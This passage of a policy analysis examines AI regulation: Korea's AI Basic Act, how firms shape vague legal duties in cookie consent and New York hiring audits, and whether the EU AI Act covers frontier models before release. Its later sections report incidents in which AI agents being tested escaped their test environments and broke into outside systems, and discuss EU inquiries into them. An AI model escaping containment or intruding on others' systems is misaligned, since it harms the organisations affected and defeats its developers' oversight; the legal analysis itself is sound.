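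Many of the transparency queries are about how to label generated content. The guidelines let a firm choose between a mark that people can see or hear and an invisible one, such as metadata that software can read. A firm that chooses the invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics object that this removes most of the reason to choose the invisible mark. The rules are looser for content that stays inside a service such as a game, and stricter for realistic deepfakes, which need a visible mark.

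The extra announcement has a purpose, because viewers can't detect an invisible mark without software. But it reaches the person using the service, who often already knows that AI made the picture. Someone who receives the picture later may see no sign that AI made it.

The Act does not distinguish visible from invisible marks, and it puts the labeling duty on "AI business operators" in general. One legal expert quoted by 조 argues that the developers of the underlying models should have to label the output, since they can build in an invisible mark and businesses that rent their models often cannot. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, had made a related point about the draft decree, asking the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of firms that build on their models.

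The draft partly did this. Min notes that a company using someone else's AI need not take its own measures if the developer has already met its obligations. But the Federation of Korean Industries complains that developers only have to make an effort to supply information, so the company using the model may be unable to tell what the developer has done.

### Should the criteria be in binding law?

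Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people will judge "significant impact" differently depending on their viewpoint. Because the phrase determines who has to comply, she argues, the Assembly or the government should define it in the Act or decree rather than in notices. ITIF wants the Assembly to amend the definitions in Article 2 of the Act itself, because a decree cannot fix a flaw in the statute.

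Criteria set early may be wrong, and binding ones are harder to withdraw than guidelines. This objection is weak for the list of fields and the meaning of "provide", because the doubtful cases, such as insurance and promotions, are familiar and officials have had the Act for almost two years. It is stronger for systems that act on their own, since nobody has much experience with them yet. For the familiar cases, a decree is a reasonable compromise because it binds firms and the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly.

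### The grace period

The ministry has put off nearly all investigations as well as fines during the grace period of at least a year. The exceptions are deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

The suspended fines were small to begin with. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or defying an order to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that makes 1 trillion won a year, the level at which a foreign company may need a representative. A firm that put its chance of being fined at one in ten could expect to save money by ignoring any duty that cost more than 3 million won to meet. An order to suspend a service could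 cost the firm far more, but the ministry would have to investigate first.

The first year of the grace period ends in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, according to 전자신문's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (2026). The government had not announced a decision. The federation argues that the transparency standard is unclear and the detailed notices are unfinished. An AI developer quoted in the federation's report fears having to rebuild a system designed for today's provisional criteria when they change.

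The cost of such rebuilding makes laws hard to correct. If most firms put off building until the criteria are final, the government can still change the rules in 2027 without forcing many of them to rebuild. But people affected by high-impact AI will have gone a year without most of the protection the Act promised them.

Small firms are the least prepared. In a survey presented at the Assembly in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups had a plan and were working on it. The survey dates from December 2025, before the duties began, so it is poor evidence of how prepared firms are a year later. Lee, who also cites the survey, opposes extending the grace period. She would bring the duties into force in stages and raise the fines, which she thinks are too low to matter to medium-sized and large companies.

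### Amendments passed and pending

The Assembly has already amended the Act more than once, mostly in ways that help the industry. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first amendment to 30 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect. According to Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025), the amendment did not change the contentious rules on regulation and penalties. It added three articles to the chapter on industry, covering the cost of using AI products and the creation of research institutes.

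A revised decree followed in July 2026. It sets out which AI products public bodies must consider first when buying, and how a state-backed venture fund may support start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). It also defines who counts as "AI-vulnerable" and so qualifies for help, a group that in the draft included jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. The government thus used its decree power to make a vague term precise, but that term determines who receives support, not who must comply. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported on the day these changes took effect that industry was still asking for criteria on high-impact AI.

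| Change | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI strategy committee, research institutes, aid for users | In force, in stages, since January 2026 | Support |
| Priority for AI in public purchasing | In force since July 2026 | Support |
| Publicly funded training data must go to a shared hub | Passed by October 2026 | Data |
| Firms must limit in advance what AI agents may do | Before the Assembly in August 2026 | New duty |
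| State designation of high-risk models | Before the Assembly in August 2026 | New category |
| AI that assigns or manages workers counts as high-impact | Before the Assembly in August 2026 | Wider scope |
| Developers add invisible marks, services add visible ones | In committee in September 2026 | Clearer duty |
| No label for minor edits such as colour correction | Before the Assembly in August 2026 | Narrower duty |

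*과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reports that the data amendment also creates a single place where people can find public and private datasets. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) is the source for most of the pending bills discussed here, and it counted nine in the six weeks to 3 August.

Several of them would change how the Act decides what to regulate. The bill on high-risk models, from members of the conservative People Power Party, is based on the view that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and little to deal with threats to national security. It would let the state single out particular models for control, so the Act would regulate AI by what a model can do as well as by where people use it. The Democratic Party's bill on agents would regulate a system's permissions and its connections to outside systems. The Progressive Party's bill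 on workers would simply extend the list, which would settle one of the doubts Kang raised.

Support measures have passed and regulatory ones have not. Regulation is more contentious, since a rule on AI managers sets employers against unions, while nobody loses much when the state funds a research institute. But the regulatory bills are less than a year old, and bills in any country often take longer than that to pass.

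### The reform group and the November policy

At the end of March 2026, about two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a group of 50 people to reconsider it, split into three divisions: legal scholars, industry and civil society. A drafting team started work in September, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The team is reviewing the Act article by article, along with the bills before the Assembly and newer subjects such as agents and robots. Where the divisions disagree sharply, it may write two versions of an article and leave the choice open. The ministry aimed to pursue the reforms in the last quarter of 2026.

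This is very early compared with the GDPR, which had applied for seven and a half years before the Commission proposed changing its central terms. The group also gives civil society a formal place in the drafting, which matters because most help desk queries come from firms.

Businesses have been the most specific about what they want. The Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests in October. One concerns the definition of generative AI, which covers systems that imitate the structure of their input data to produce output. The federation fears this could include software that only calculates a score or probability, and wants to limit the definition to systems meant to create text, images or similar content. It also wants firms that turn ordinary office AI into a high-impact service to be responsible for doing so, and wants developers to have a duty to give those firms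 the information they need. The EU's Omnibus on AI gave firms that adapt other companies' AI a similar claim to information. In return for the developers' duty, the federation would drop the rule that operators publish their safeguards online, so the public would see less.

Other requests are mainly about certainty. Drug companies, for example, cannot tell whether the guidelines' exemption for research tools covers software that predicts toxicity.

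On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president oversees, set a wider policy that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, and should clarify standards for firms rather than add duties. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the committee's reason was the large number of bills. Members of the present Assembly proposed 477 that mention AI in about 29 months, against 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The policy exempts defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and fields such as data centres where a separate law would be quicker. The government will also legislate fast if AI misuse becomes a real danger to life or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

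The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, wants ministries to treat the Act as the centre of all AI legislation so that firms can predict what is coming (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*). Consistency would spare firms from reconciling dozens of separate laws, but it could also make the Act harder to correct. If later laws on medicine, hiring and finance all borrow "high-impact AI" from Article 2, replacing that category will mean rewriting them too. Bell's point about rules that support other law would then apply to Article 2.

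### Learning without enforcement

Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for debating amendments from the day the Act took effect, because legislators had written it before anyone fully understood how the technology and its uses would develop. Supporters of the Korean approach can point out that the government has more or less done this. It has collected hundreds of questions, brought critics and companies into one drafting process, and kept its decisions easy to change.

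Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported for the newspaper Hankyung that civil society groups called the draft decree "virtually non-existent" regulation, while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness. Min expects serious oversight to come from Korea's data protection law, which is enforced by an agency with real powers.

The critics are right that the help desk reveals little about whether the duties prevent harm, although firms' questions do show where the wording is unclear. An investigation would show whether a bank's risk plan caught a biased scoring model, but the ministry has put nearly all investigations on hold, and courts have no fines to review. Jeong Jun-hwa, of the Assembly's research service, told the November seminar that when an agent takes many steps in a short time, investigators may be unable to find the step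 that went wrong without records made for that purpose. He also wants legislators to study the effects of a rule before adopting it, which is hard if nobody has enforced the existing rules.

A single grace period also treats clear and unclear duties alike. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot is clear without a notice from the ministry, so the ministry could start enforcing it in January. It could wait to enforce the duties for high-impact and high-performance AI until it has issued the notices on them. Companies would lose little, and officials would have real cases to learn from.

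## Who ends up deciding what the vague terms mean?

Firms must act on a vague duty before a court has interpreted it. They hire staff, write policies and buy software, and by the time a judge or regulator considers the duty, these arrangements may look like the normal way to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates come to shape what the law means.

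### From civil rights to privacy

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines how American employers responded to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but does not define it. Employers left it to personnel managers and lawyers to interpret the law, and these staff saw their job mainly as keeping the company out of court. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other companies copied them. Employees with grievances went to the diversity officer instead of a judge, so the company was applying the law to itself.

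Judges completed the process by gradually deferring to these arrangements. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains that they at first only mentioned that an employer had a complaints procedure, then treated it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, and eventually some accepted its existence as sufficient. The Supreme Court encouraged this by suggesting in *Meritor* (1986) that a good procedure might protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and by turning that suggestion into a formal defence in *Faragher* (1998). An employer who relies on the defence must have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, so an unenforced policy should not be enough, although on paper it looks much the same as an enforced one.

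Waldman, a law professor, argues that privacy law is developing in the same way. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance software, and watched product demonstrations. Duties such as "privacy by design" (considering privacy throughout a product's development) are unclear enough that a company's own staff can decide what the law requires. Many staff treat these duties as a lawsuit risk to manage, and produce checklists, training and records that do little for the people whose data the company holds.

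This is good evidence of what happens inside companies, but weaker evidence of whether courts and regulators accept the results. In 2020, Waldman thought the process was incomplete and reversible, though he found that some statutes and regulators' orders already treated such paperwork as compliance. The GDPR also gives in-house staff a formal role. In his later book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman asks whether a law can work when it relies on a company's own privacy professionals to interpret it and monitor compliance.

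### Consent banners

Cookie banners are easier to study than office procedures because anyone can visit a website. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most visited UK websites in September 2019 for banners from five leading consent platforms, companies that supply ready-made banners. They collected usable data from 680 sites and applied three minimum tests based on EU law. Visitors had to consent by a clear action such as clicking a button, refusing had to take no more clicks than accepting, and optional boxes had to start unticked.

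Only 80 of the 680 sites (11.8%) passed all three tests. About a third treated actions such as scrolling, or simply visiting the site, as consent. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance. Actual compliance among these sites was probably lower, since the researchers did not test whether a site obeyed a refusal. But their sample left out sites with other kinds of banner, so the 11.8% figure does not describe UK websites in general.

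The researchers also showed banners to a small group of 40 people in the United States, mostly students, as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

The consent platforms played much the same role as Edelman's personnel managers. Some of their set-up tools let a website choose implied consent for EU visitors, which the GDPR does not allow, so a site owner could buy a compliance product and still break the law. Vagueness explains only part of this, since the GDPR's preamble expressly rejects pre-ticked boxes and more than half the sites still had them.

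In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator tried to change these habits, under consent rules the UK kept after leaving the EU. By January the ICO (2025) had checked the 200 most popular sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. In December it announced that 979 of the top 1,000 sites passed its tests. Of these, 415 had passed without help. The other 564 changed their practices after the regulator wrote to them, opened an investigation or, in 17 cases, issued a preliminary enforcement notice. Platforms that supply nearly 80% of the top 500 sites also changed their default settings.

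These results are not directly comparable with the 2020 study, because the ICO tested only advertising cookies on the largest sites and was reporting on its own campaign. But seven years after the GDPR took effect, the ICO got more than 500 sites to abandon practices they had chosen, so the industry's early interpretation of the law was not locked in.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 EU websites, in which 65.4% of the sites with a reject option set analytics or advertising cookies even after a refusal, and 90.2% broke at least one GDPR requirement. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), a study of 14,000 popular domains, found that some had dropped manipulative designs seen in earlier research. But it lists 19 such designs, compared with ten in the earlier study. Some of the increase may come from closer inspection, but it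 is also consistent with the industry replacing old tricks with new ones.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers who use it must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law may therefore cover one employer but not another that uses identical software, and only the employers know how much weight their recruiters give its scores.

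*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as job seekers would, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the audit rule, since an employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The paper calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't count the employers that should comply and don't.

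Each audit must report an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate (0.4) by the men's (0.5) gives a ratio of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer whose software scored 0.3 could comply with the local law by publishing that figure.

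In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have a strong incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to them. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the researchers note that such a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines, which they put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

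Gerchick and colleagues later searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and the audits often lacked demographic data. If the example included 20 more applicants who did not state their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.67. The researchers found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

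Lobbying shaped the definition. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked under the law, most of them in auditing, and read 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments, and auditors would earn more under a broader law, so neither group is neutral. But the comments are public, so anyone can compare them with the final rules.

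The city could have challenged employers' readings, but it rarely did. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations in December 2025. Until then it had mainly waited for complaints, although applicants who never receive a notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

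### Who fills in the AI Act

In American employment law, judges took years to accept companies' procedures as compliance. The EU AI Act builds in a similar deference from the start by presuming that systems built to harmonised technical standards comply. The Commission reviews each standard first, so industry cannot grant itself that presumption, but the people who draft the standard have a lot of influence over what compliance means.

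National standards bodies send experts to the European committee that drafts the AI standards. Employers generally pay for these experts' time, which favours large companies over small companies and charities. The Act calls for a balanced representation of interests, and the EU funds some consumer and trade union organisations to take part in standards work. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the balance is right, and the European Ombudsman has called for more transparency. The only finished standard covers quality management and consists of procedures. Waldman warns that companies can easily satisfy such rules on paper.

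Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, counts more than 1,000 participants in the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, including companies whose models the Code would cover. He objects that the firms creating systemic risk are helping to define it, and expects them to favour risks they can measure. One draft moved risks to fundamental rights from the list developers must assess to a list they might consider. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators. The final Code still does not include risks to fundamental rights among its four compulsory ones, though developers must look beyond those four.

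Both changes made things easier for developers, but that does not prove developers caused them. The independent experts who wrote the drafts may have been persuaded by good arguments. Carey compares the texts but does not trace who asked for the changes. To show influence, a researcher would have to match companies' requests with later changes, as the public comments made possible in New York.

The Code's reporting deadlines and Meta's refusal to sign suggest that developers did not get everything they might have wanted. But the Code still lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. This is the vaguest part of the duty, and the part where a developer's interests are most likely to differ from the public's.

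### The case for involving firms

Regulators need firms because firms know things that nobody else does. Several of the New York auditors struggled to get data from software vendors, and without it they could not do a proper audit. The developer of an AI model likewise knows how its safeguards work and where they have failed. Rules written without such knowledge may require useless tests. Independent scientists also make mistakes. Carey describes EU rules on fishing nets that were meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach, because removing the largest fish leaves fewer of the fish most likely to produce large offspring.

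Involving firms can also improve compliance. Some of the auditors in New York said that the law had led clients to take AI ethics more seriously. One called it a "first pancake", which comes out badly but makes the next ones better. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, similarly argues that managers' versions of the law do not always harm equality at work. The ICO's campaign is stronger evidence. The consent platforms had earlier spread a worse reading of the law to many websites at once, and they spread a better one the same way when they changed their defaults.

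Courts and regulators have also rejected industry readings of the GDPR and the directive before it. Google argued unsuccessfully that it did not have a controller's duties for its search results, Meta lost both of its legal justifications for personalised advertising, and SCHUFA could not leave responsibility for its credit scores to lenders. New York employers, however, can make an argument similar to SCHUFA's with little risk. The European rulings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Edelman's theory, in which courts end up accepting whatever companies have built.

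The corrections came late, however. Meta personalised advertising under the GDPR for more than five years before it began asking for consent. The corrections also depended on someone who knew enough to complain. The applicant in the SCHUFA case knew that a lender had refused her and could ask about her score, but many job seekers in New York can't tell whether software assessed them.

### Useful expertise and convenient definitions

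A firm's expertise is most useful on questions of fact. An employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and a developer can measure how much its model helps someone break into a computer network. But deciding how much weight is "substantial", or how much help is too much, means judging what the law should tolerate. The firm has no special insight into that, and it benefits from an answer that favours it. The same applies to the Korean business lobby's request to treat in-house AI separately. Companies know best how they use such tools, but they are no better placed than others to judge whether a job applicant needs less protection from them.

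This distinction is harder to keep in practice, because whoever chooses the test can influence the result. One New York auditor said it would be easy to pick data that gave "stellar results", and that the city's guidance hardly covered how to choose the data. A regulator can therefore rely more on a firm's expertise when someone with no stake in the outcome can repeat the measurement. The ICO could do this by visiting websites. In New York, an outsider would need the employer's internal records just to establish whether the law applied.

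More detailed laws may not solve the problem. Waldman argues that vagueness is only one cause, because a firm can follow an exact procedure without achieving the law's purpose. New York's law has both weaknesses. Its scope depends on the vague word "substantially", and its audit duty specifies the exact calculations but does not require an employer to fix any problems it finds.

The rule against pre-ticked boxes, by contrast, is precise about the result. Many websites broke it, but none could plausibly argue that a pre-ticked box was consent, and a regulator could check a thousand sites for such simple faults. Such precision makes violations easier to find and correct. Legislators could not easily write a similar rule in the AI Act for the "appropriate" accuracy of a hiring tool, or for acceptable risk from a frontier model, because the right answer depends on the use and changes with the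 technology.

A vague duty also has an advantage over a detailed procedure. Completing every step of a compulsory procedure usually gives a company a good defence, even if the procedure achieved nothing. Under a vague duty, a court can still reject a company's claim that its measures were "appropriate", as one rejected Meta's reliance on its "legitimate interests", but only if someone brings a case.

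## Do these laws reach frontier AI before it is released?

A court can reject a firm's convenient reading of a vague duty only if the law covers what the firm did. The EU AI Act ties most of its duties to a product reaching the market, but developers of frontier AI test and use their models before customers can buy them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, so they are the hardest test so far of whether interpretation can extend a law's scope.

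### The market trigger

Under the definitions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. That means supplying it, even for free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A second trigger, "putting into service", applies only to AI systems, which combine models with other parts, such as a chat window. It includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.

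*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who describes the Act as "product legislation". Applying the law at release suits a toaster, which can't harm customers until it leaves the factory. A frontier model can do harm earlier, because its developer may connect it to real computer systems long before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's estimate that, in early 2026, developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

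Two exclusions reinforce the market trigger. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Omnibus on AI did not change either exclusion.

Other texts suggest the opposite. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports the Commission's view that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training. The law firm Freshfields links this to the Act's preamble, under which developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and protect the model throughout its life cycle. *Recital 97*, also in the preamble, deals with when the duties for models begin.

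| Text | Legal force | Effect before release |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Binding | Exempts AI built only for scientific research |
| Article 2(8) | Binding | Exempts testing, except in real-world conditions |
| Article 55 | Binding | Covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use |
| *Recital 97* | Helps to interpret the articles but cannot override them | Duties apply "once" a model is on the market |
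| Life-cycle guideline | Does not bind courts | The life cycle begins with the main training run |

According to one European Commission page, the EU AI Act does not apply to research and development before release, but according to another, providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk.

One way to reconcile these texts is to separate when the duties begin from the period they cover. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, an agent built on it escapes from a test in March, and the developer releases the model in June. The duties begin in June, but they may require the developer to have assessed and reduced the model's risks since January. If the developer never releases the model, the duties never begin, even though the agent escaped. In March, neither the developer nor the AI Office can be sure whether the duties will ever apply.

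### Models that only staff use

It is a separate question whether the Act covers a model that a company gives only to its own staff. Pistillo examines arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act could cover much of this use. His most persuasive argument has three steps:

1. Staff can do little with a bare model, so the company builds it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to its servers.
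2. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU, so the company puts the system into service when it gives it to staff there.
3. Under *Recital 97*, a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service has also placed the model on the market.

The recital then exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. "Always" could mean that the exemption does not apply to these models, or only that they have no special exemptions once they are on the market.

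Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the agent or its output. An engineer using the agent in San Francisco is not using it in the EU, but a colleague in a European office may be. Pistillo adds that the Act covers foreign providers of AI systems if people use the system's output in the EU, for example if an American laboratory sends an agent's research results to its European staff.

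The exemption for scientific research could cover some of these cases, but the Act does not define scientific research. The preamble distinguishes it from research to develop products, and Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to explain the difference. That law limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, whereas product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, the Act might exempt a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not an agent that improves the training of the company's next product.

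Pistillo accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The GDPR's broad notion of research does not depend on scale either. But if courts adopted the chemicals test, a developer whose agent had escaped would struggle to show that its work had been done under controlled conditions.

It is still unclear whether the Act applies to the summer incidents, because Pistillo thinks it probably does not cover testing before internal use. A developer can therefore argue that it was still testing the model and not yet using it. Testing is hard to distinguish from use when staff test an agent by giving it real tasks.

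### The AI Office's inquiries

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the summary of its account in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

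Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the same day that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the recipients. On security, the office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Five days earlier, the Commission's independent experts had held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The experts warned that many such incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

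Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to the same report, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information so far and was assessing the answers (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

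The Commission seems to think the Act covers at least some testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when models escaped from a test. This would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any tests. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, so the question will probably remain after the first two cases.

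### The argument that the Act applies

The case for coverage has four premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer models with systemic risk in the EU, so Article 55 binds them.
2. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, including the period before release.
3. The models that escaped had a sufficient connection to the EU market.
4. The companies had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of an escape.

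The first premise is hard to dispute, and the wording of Article 55 gives the second good support. The third is the weakest. A company could meet it by releasing the model later, or by already using it internally in the EU. Bot Mutiny quotes a broader theory from a Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that has customers in the EU and that OpenAI's agent had broken into.

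This theory confuses two parts of the Act. The definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but supplying a model is what triggers the duties. A factory explosion, for example, can affect the market without anyone supplying a product.

The Commission also compares an escaped agent to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Laboratory safety rules apply to laboratories because they handle dangerous material, whether or not they sell anything. The comparison is therefore a good argument for writing a similar rule for AI, but a weaker argument that a product law already contains one.

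The fourth premise depends on evidence the companies hold. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks, not to prevent every accident. A developer that had tested its containment carefully might have complied and still lost control of an agent. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would make each company's records from before the escape more important than the damage afterwards.

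### The argument that it does not

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. A developer's duties for a model begin only when it places the model on the market.
2. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.
3. A developer does not supply a model that escapes from a test.
4. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes roughly this view. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, and that calling an escape "putting into service" is a bit of a stretch.

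His objection is strongest on the third premise, because "supply" ordinarily implies a decision to provide something. EU product liability law partly supports the objection, since a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Soares reports that Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

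The first premise is less certain. Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while they are still developing it, so at least one duty begins before release. Under the life-cycle argument, once a model is on the market, other duties may also cover its earlier development.

The fourth premise does not help a company that was testing a model already on the market, because Article 2(8) covers only testing done before a model is placed on the market. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not define in general terms, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. The Commission could argue that an agent with internet access was working in such conditions. But the Act's rules on real-world testing are designed for planned trials, usually with human participants and approval from the authorities, so they do not fit an accident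 well.

The Act probably covers the incidents if the developer later released the model that escaped, and probably doesn't if the model was never used beyond testing. The Commission's broader theory would cover both cases, but it has the least support in the text. Courts are also cautious about interpreting a provision broadly when it carries large fines. OpenAI could also object that it disclosed its incident in July, before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines on 2 August.

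### What regulators could do about an unreleased model

Even if a ruling found that the Act applies, the AI Office's strongest powers, which are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, would do little when the model isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also reply that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer fixes the problem.

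Pandit also suggests checking whether companies are keeping their promises in the Code of Practice. Those promises cover a model's whole life cycle, so they suit the incidents better than a power to recall a product does. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act, so the legal doubt remains.

Other laws, such as those against hacking, can apply whether or not the software is for sale, which supports Dickinson's view that general laws often outlast specific ones. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit. These laws apply only after a break-in, however, and courts would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for an act it did not intend. Liability is also unsettled in the EU. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led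 Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, discusses the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive.

### What each outcome would mean for the frame

If the Court of Justice eventually upheld the Commission's broad theory, vague wording would have extended the law beyond its original trigger. General duties such as "assess and mitigate" and a broad idea of the life cycle would have covered conduct that the drafters of a product law did not foresee. That would be the best evidence so far that broad terms can help a law adapt to frontier AI.

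Even under the official's theory, the AI Office could act only after an agent had escaped and affected the EU market. It could not act against an equally careless developer whose agents stayed contained, and a firm could not know before running a test whether the law would cover that test.

A narrower ruling, covering only models that developers later release or use internally, would refine the law without changing its basic structure. It would also give developers a reason not to release a model that misbehaved in testing, which might benefit the public. But a developer could still use that model in other parts of the world, where the Act doesn't apply.

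If the Court ruled that the Act does not apply, refining its most important vague words, "assess and mitigate", would not address risks that arise before the trigger. That would not yet show lock-in, because legislators could still add a duty on testing, just as they added a ban on non-consensual sexual images within months of the Grok episode. Lock-in would be a better explanation if officials accepted that the trigger was wrong and still kept it.

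So far, the Commission's public position makes an amendment less likely. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. If legislators believe this, they have little reason to reopen the Act until a court rules otherwise. At the pace of its GDPR rulings, the Court would not do so until the early 2030s. The companies may also offer commitments that satisfy the AI Office, as X did with the Irish data protection regulator, and then no court would rule on the question.

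### California's trigger is training

California chose a different approach in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer can have duties before it has a model to sell. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

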